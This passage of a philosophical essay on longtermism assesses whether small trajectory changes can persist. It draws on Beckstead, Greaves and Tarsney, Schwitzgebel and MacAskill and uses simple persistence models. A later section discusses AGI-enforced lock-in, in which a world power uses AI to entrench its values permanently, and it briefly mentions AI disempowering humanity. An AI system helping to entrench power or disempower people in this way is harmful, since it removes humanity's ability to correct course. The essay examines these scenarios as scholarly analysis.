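Beckstead concedes that the sign could go the other way. Someone else might calculate that moving a year faster loses 100 expected years, and he says he is "open to that". He thinks it unlikely that all the effects cancel out and leave almost nothing. An exact balance would be a strange coincidence, but this point is weaker than it looks, because knowing the size of the possible effects doesn't help anyone choose whether to speed things up. A person who thinks a gain of 100 years and a loss of 100 years equally likely should expect no benefit from speeding things up, even if they are certain that the effect is large. If they became 55% confident of the gain, they should expect to gain ten years, so a little evidence about the sign would be very valuable.

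### The case for broad strategies

Another reason Beckstead prefers broad strategies is that prediction is hard. People can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each one. Smaller trajectory changes are too numerous for that, and often nobody can recognise them in advance. No one could have foreseen how far the effects of Jesus's life would spread. The framers of the US Constitution could tell that their decisions might matter for a long time, but they would still have found it hard to say which clauses would do the most good. Beckstead argues that the worse people are at predicting something, the less their plans should depend on specific predictions about it. He therefore suggests improving education, parenting, science and political systems, and spreading humanitarian values. He hopes these efforts would produce many small, good trajectory changes that nobody has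 to identify beforehand.

A targeted plan may need many speculative steps to succeed, and the people carrying it out may have little idea whether they are making progress. A broad strategy, such as improving education, still has value if one expected benefit never arrives, because an educated public is useful in many different futures.

But Beckstead admits that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach, or how good they are on the whole. He says that someone who cares most about the far future but still judges good works by ordinary standards is in effect betting that these effects will do more good than the best targeted efforts. He doesn't claim to know that the bet is a good one. His examples are evidence that some hugely important changes are unpredictable, but a supporter of broad strategies also needs to believe that better schools and kinder values make good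 changes more likely than bad ones. That is plausible, but his examples do little to support it, and it is the part of the case that needs the most work.

Greaves and Tarsney are more doubtful about trying to improve values and institutions permanently. Enormous numbers of talented people have been trying to do this for thousands of years, in competing directions, so one more person may add very little. Unlike extinction, such improvements also have no clear mechanism to make them last. Any estimate rests on highly subjective probabilities. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that it may be sensible to start by assuming that a given choice hardly affects the long-run future, and to let weak evidence shift that assumption only slightly.

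Greaves and Tarsney are more favourable when a broad improvement reduces existential risk in a way that someone can describe. More than half of the world's countries have health systems that fall short of the International Health Regulations, a set of minimum international standards. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered what it would take to bring all of them up to standard, so that doctors could detect a pandemic wherever it began. They found that, on most estimates of extinction risk, the project would save more expected lives per dollar than handing out malaria bednets, even if lowering that risk were its only benefit. Greaves and Tarsney find this convincing. Better health care also does a great deal of ordinary good, so the broad and targeted approaches recommend much the same thing here.

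### A few special actions, or nearly all of them?

If broad strategies work as well as Beckstead hopes, the far future matters to many more decisions than the usual examples suggest. Greaves and Tarsney describe two versions of longtermism that differ on this. On *minimal longtermism*, it is extremely important that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. This could be true even if there were no other good way to improve the far future and most decisions had nothing to do with it. It might require less than 2% of the world's income. On *expansive longtermism*, there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, how good an option is depends mainly on how it affects the far future in nearly all decisions, and this would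 probably remain true for decades even if people devoted more than half of the world's income to improving it.

They think the standard argument supports only the minimal version. They discuss what they call the "many levers" argument for the expansive one. Growth, population, education and norms of tolerance each probably make some difference to the far future, and almost every choice affects at least one of them. A person who eats a nutritious breakfast works a little better that day and so adds very slightly to economic growth. If the future is big enough, even that small effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes.

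This argument extends Beckstead's point about effects that don't cancel to everything people do. It has the same weakness, because nobody can say which breakfast is better for the far future. It also works only if the stakes are astronomical. If money spent directly on reducing existential risk does only ten or a hundred times as much good as the best ordinary charity, a breakfast's effect on the far future may be too small to outweigh the pleasure of eating it. Greaves and Tarsney call the argument suggestive but inconclusive.

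Greaves and Tarsney find that settling space and patient philanthropy are plausible exceptions to the focus on technological risk. Patient philanthropy relies on literal compounding, since donors invest their money for decades or centuries and leave later people to spend it. Waiting does more good if the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good. Governments might seize the fund, or its future managers might spend it badly, but Greaves and Tarsney think at least some additional saving of this kind would be worthwhile.

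### Rich and poor countries

Beckstead's most contested use of ripple effects is a short passage on saving lives in his dissertation. He argues that richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving lives there may have larger ripple effects. It therefore seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, though he says the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

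Because of that last condition, the passage doesn't imply that donors should send their money to rich countries, where saving a life usually costs far more. Beckstead later added a note saying that he doesn't think lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable, and that it is generally best for public health to give priority to worse-off countries.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary cites the passage as one way individual longtermists have deepened "a racist strain" in the movement's thinking. She acknowledges the note but objects that Beckstead has not disavowed the reasoning behind his claim. She objects more broadly that people who compare outcomes by detached calculations of wellbeing can't see injustices that can be understood only through their history. On that view, a calculation that starts from how productive people are now leaves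 out how some countries became rich and others poor.

Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) answers a similar charge from another critic, Émile Torres. Belfield says longtermism doesn't commit anyone to giving money to the rich. Longtermists might fund scientists in wealthy countries, but they hope to benefit future generations, who have no vote and no way to defend themselves. This is a fair defence of longtermism in general, but it doesn't address Beckstead's comparison between two lives.

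That comparison is weak even if we accept Beckstead's framework. Productivity and innovation are evidence that a person will make progress happen sooner. But Beckstead thinks faster progress matters little apart from its effect on existential risk, which he admits could be good or bad. Someone else would have eventually made most of an extra innovator's discoveries. To show that saving one life matters more for the far future than saving another, he would need evidence that saving it makes a lasting difference to the trajectory, and a country's income is poor evidence of that.

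## Can influence last without a lock-in event?

Most of the differences people make eventually disappear. A good law lapses, or someone else would have passed the same law ten years later. If the expected effect of everything short of extinction also fades, Beckstead's smaller trajectory changes are worth about as much as ordinary good works.

### Not knowing the sign

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that our decisions should ignore effects more than a billion years away, partly because nobody can tell whether those effects will be good or bad. He illustrates this with two stories that he doesn't want anyone to act on.

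In one story, humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years and badly damage the planet in the process. A year of Earth with people and other thriving species is worth 100 units, a year with the other species alone is worth 1, and a year on the damaged planet is worth half a unit. Over a billion years, carrying on yields about 501 million units, while dying out peacefully now yields a billion. This implies that people should stop having children and leave the Earth to other species. In the other story, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but it frightens any survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. The war raises humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%, which implies that we should start it.

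Schwitzgebel thinks these stories are no less plausible than the ones longtermists tell, and that people pick whichever appeals to them. But rough parity between good and bad effects isn't enough for his argument, because he accepts that if the odds were 50.1% to 49.9%, with trillions of lives at stake, a longtermist could build a case on the difference. He therefore suggests that, for an effect of any given size, we should perhaps be exactly 50% confident that it is good. The stories are a reason to distrust long-run estimates, but they don't establish an exact balance. He also makes an exception for obliterating the Earth, which he concedes would probably make the far future worse. It is much harder to be confident about the billion-year effects of a slightly kinder social norm, so his objection applies more strongly to smaller trajectory changes than to extinction.

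### How fast effects wash out

Schwitzgebel also argues that even if we knew which effects were good, they would be very unlikely to survive. If an action has a 50% chance of washing out each century, its chance of having the intended effect after a billion years is one in 2<sup>10,000,000</sup>, a number with about three million digits. He then assumes, more generously, a 1% chance that humanity nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values within 10,000 years, and after that only a 1% chance per million years that this washes out. Even if the lock-in happens, its chance of lasting a further billion years is only 0.004%.

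But on those assumptions, the good values would last 100 million years on average. With a 1% chance of getting that far, they would last a million years in expectation, which is still a very long time. Schwitzgebel argues against counting effects beyond the first billion years, and he leaves open whether we should stop counting after ten thousand, a million or ten million years.

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a model that counts the earlier years too. A philanthropist can spend a million dollars on public health, for an expected gain of 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk. Tarsney very cautiously assumes that the second option raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. After that, other events can erase the difference. A catastrophe may destroy the civilisation the money helped to save, or,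 if humanity has died out, another species or an alien civilisation may take its place. If these events come at a combined rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is $e^{-rt}$, so *r* works like a discount rate.

If people begin settling other stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing existential risk does more good as long as *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. If they never leave the solar system, this holds only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Space settlement raises the threshold because far more people would live in later years. The inputs are deliberately pessimistic. If the money instead lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system comes to hold a hundred times as much value as it does today, the threshold without space settlement rises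 to about 0.006.

Uncertainty about *r* also strengthens the longtermist case. Tarsney calculates that if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is then no more than one in a million, reducing existential risk is at least 47 times as valuable as the health programme. The case now rests on small chances of enormous value, which again raises Beckstead's problem of fanaticism.

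These thresholds are for existential risk. Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for values and institutions, because people can undo a reform, or achieve it later if the first attempt fails. Civilisation could also return after human extinction. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill says that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild it. But Tarsney thinks replacements for humanity appear no more than once per million years on average, whereas a failed reform may succeed a generation later.

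### What centuries of evidence can show

Beckstead's examples of Christianity and the US Constitution are evidence that some effects wash out slowly, and neither depended on anything becoming permanently fixed at one moment. But both are famous successes. A sceptical commenter on Beckstead's 2013 post asked what predictable influence the writings of Peter Abelard, a leading twelfth-century theologian, have had on modern values. The commenter also expected changes to the American political system or to Islam to matter as little in five thousand years as changes to Old Kingdom Egypt matter now. Beckstead answered that he meant unpredictable effects. He later granted that the specific details of most standards will very plausibly wash out.

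Christianity also shows how hard it is to tell whether a lasting influence is good overall, even with two thousand years of hindsight. Another commenter suggested that if Pontius Pilate's rule was responsible for the rise of Christianity, it was also responsible for religious wars, religious tolerance, parts of the Enlightenment and the Holocaust.

Economists have tried to measure persistence more systematically. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 with towns where they hadn't. The towns with medieval pogroms had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, as one would expect if newcomers bring different values.

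Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) makes the main statistical criticism of such studies. Neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways, so a hundred towns provide fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence, and the usual tests can make a link look far more certain than it is. Kelly re-examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. In most of them, replacing the historical variable with artificial noise that varied gradually across the map commonly gave a better fit. This criticism of the method doesn't show that any particular link is false.

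If the German link is real and 90% of the original difference between the towns survived for 600 years, about 10<sup>−76</sup> of it would remain after a million years of fading at the same rate. The fading might slow down, but we can't tell from 600 years of data whether it will. Two thousand years of Christianity don't help much either. If Christianity had a one-in-100,000 chance of losing its influence each year, it had a 98% chance of lasting this long. If the annual chance was one in 10 billion, it was practically certain to. Its survival so far is almost equally likely at either rate, yet the first implies an average life of 100,000 years and the second 10 billion. We can use history to rule out very fast fading, but not to distinguish between the slow rates that matter here.

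### Two norms

A simple illustration shows how slow the rate has to be. Imagine that society always follows either a better norm or a worse one, and that each year it switches to the other with probability *s*. If it has the better norm now, its chance of having it next year is 1 − *s*. If it has the worse one, its chance of having the better one next year is *s*. So starting with the better norm makes a difference of 1 − 2*s* after one year and (1 − 2*s*)<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The 2 is there because, as in Tarsney's model, society can lose the better norm or get it later anyway. Over an endless future, the head start is worth

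$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-2s)^t=\frac{1}{2s}$$

years of the better norm. If *s* is 0.001, that is 500 years. If *s* is one in 10 billion, it is 5 billion years, or about 4.3 billion if the future lasts only 10 billion.

Neither case involves a lock-in event, because the chance of switching is the same every year and nothing ever becomes impossible to undo. But the head start lasts for a large part of the future only if society switches no more than about once in all that time. Beckstead's standard of making the future one millionth better is less demanding. If the better norm makes each year 1% better, meeting that standard over 10 billion years requires a head start worth a million years, which means one switch every two million years on average. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, so we have no example of a norm lasting that long.

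We don't have to be confident that switching is so rare, though. Suppose there is a 99% chance that *s* is 0.001 and a 1% chance that it is one in 10 billion. Over a 10-billion-year future, the expected value of the head start is about 43 million years, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance. The value of a smaller trajectory change therefore depends much more on the chance that the norm will be almost permanent than on how long norms usually last.

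### Influence without a lasting state

Influence can also last when nothing stays the same. Suppose 10% of people hold some value, and each member of a new generation copies the values of a randomly chosen member of the last. The share drifts up and down by luck, but the expected share stays at 10%. Eventually only one value remains, so the share is either 0% or 100%. Since the expected share is still 10%, the chance of ending at 100% must be 10%. A campaign that raises the initial share to 10.1% therefore raises the value's chance of prevailing by 0.1 percentage points. The end state is permanent, but no single person or event decides it, and the campaign may have ended long before.

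Tarsney mentions a case in which the end state isn't fixed either. Society's moral values move one step up or down in each period, with equal probability. Pushing society from +2 to +3 raises its expected position by one step at every later time, even though it will soon leave +3 and may well fall below +2.

This depends on the scale having no limits. Suppose it has a top and a bottom, 100 steps apart. If society stays forever at whichever end it reaches first, an extra step up raises its chance of finishing at the top by one percentage point, much as in the copying example. If it bounces off the ends and keeps moving, hardly any of the effect is left after ten thousand moves. So unless values can keep getting better or worse without limit, diffuse influence lasts only if something eventually becomes fixed or society moves extremely slowly.

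The copying also has to be unbiased. If one person in a thousand picks a value at random in each generation, the campaign's extra 0.1 points shrink by a thousandth each time and eventually disappear. If people are even slightly more likely to copy better values, as someone who believes in convergence on the best path might expect, a good value that starts with 10% of a large population will almost always prevail, with or without the campaign.

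### Where lock-in begins

Whether these examples involve lock-in depends on the definition. The word suggests a state that society can't escape. MacAskill objects that this leaves out one of his main cases, in which powerful people could change society but never want to. Lock-in could instead mean that a state is very likely to persist. But a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts, with no single state lasting long. Or one event might settle which country dominates the world, and so affect how good the far future is, even if that country's system of government later changes beyond recognition.

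The best definition of lock-in MacAskill knows of comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say that a feature is locked in at a given time if there was "notable uncertainty" beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. In their account of a global lock-in of values, powerful actors might adopt many different values beforehand, but are very unlikely to adopt any from outside a much smaller set afterwards.

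This definition covers cases where things keep changing, but it doesn't say how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large the reduction must be. MacAskill therefore sees no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence, and treats persistent path dependence as the central idea. That seems right, because the value of the head start in the two-norm example rises smoothly as *s* falls. If people were unsure which norm society would adopt, adopting the better one would be lock-in when *s* is one in 10 billion but not when *s* is 0.001, and no particular value in between marks the boundary. In the copying example, lock-in comes only when one value has nearly taken over, long after the campaign made its difference. Tarsney's unlimited random steps never produce lock-in, because uncertainty about where society will end up keeps growing.

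### How switching could become rare

MacAskill grants that history has been in constant flux, but points out that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles. Past rulers died, couldn't determine their successors' values and couldn't build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work people can, might change all of this. A world power could have an AGI enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in many places, and reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Rulers could live indefinitely, as people or digital minds, and could design the next generation to share their values, so that nobody would want to rebel. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first groups to settle them could keep them permanently. MacAskill expects the variance in the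 future's possible value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

Schwitzgebel doubts that we could bind creative and intelligent descendants to our values forever, but this doubt is much weaker if rulers can design their descendants. He also thinks a rigid system might fail when it met unforeseen problems. MacAskill's answer is that surprises will become rarer as technology advances and there is less left to discover. This is speculative, and a system meant to last a billion years would have a long time to encounter even a rare surprise.

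Lock-in can happen in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for only ten years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 4% chance of getting through 30 stages and so lasting more than 10 billion years. If it instead had a 90% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be less than one in 30,000. MacAskill and Schwitzgebel reach such different conclusions largely because they disagree about whether the chances of survival improve over time like this. MacAskill's historical evidence includes Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such cases are good evidence that people in power try to entrench their views, but not that each success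 secures twice as much time as the last.

If something eventually stops the switching, earlier influence only has to survive until then. MacAskill suggests that the US Constitution's influence might last in this way. If the United States were first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and founded AGI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, the framers would have steered the far future without locking in anything themselves. In the two-norm example, let *s* be 0.001 for a century and then zero. About 82% of the head start survives the century and then lasts for ever. Over 10 billion years, that is worth about 8.2 billion years, compared with 500 years if the switching had continued.

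### Must everything pass through superintelligence?

In the comments on Beckstead's 2013 post, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if machine superintelligence is largely inevitable, nearly all of our influence on the far future must come through our influence on its development. He found it implausible that donations to fight malaria would affect that development more than direct research would, though he admitted that people understood ripple effects poorly. He had originally written of a superintelligent "singleton", a single power in control of the world. When another reader questioned that assumption, he deleted the word and said his point didn't need it.

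Eliezer Yudkowsky, from the same institute, described the future as a pass-fail test in which either someone builds a stable, self-improving AI with good aims or something permanently prevents it. Beckstead agreed that thresholds like this were important possibilities. But he also took decentralised futures seriously, including ones with markets and democracies, and thought continuous trajectory changes might be very relevant there.

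Muehlhauser's premise is compatible with diffuse influence. Schools, religions and constitutions shape the people who develop superintelligence, so a small change in norms can also affect the future through how superintelligence is developed. Yudkowsky's pass-fail test is a stronger objection to the importance of smaller trajectory changes, because it implies that a slightly better norm matters only if it changes the odds of passing. In a decentralised future, such a norm could also matter by slightly increasing one group's share of the world's resources.
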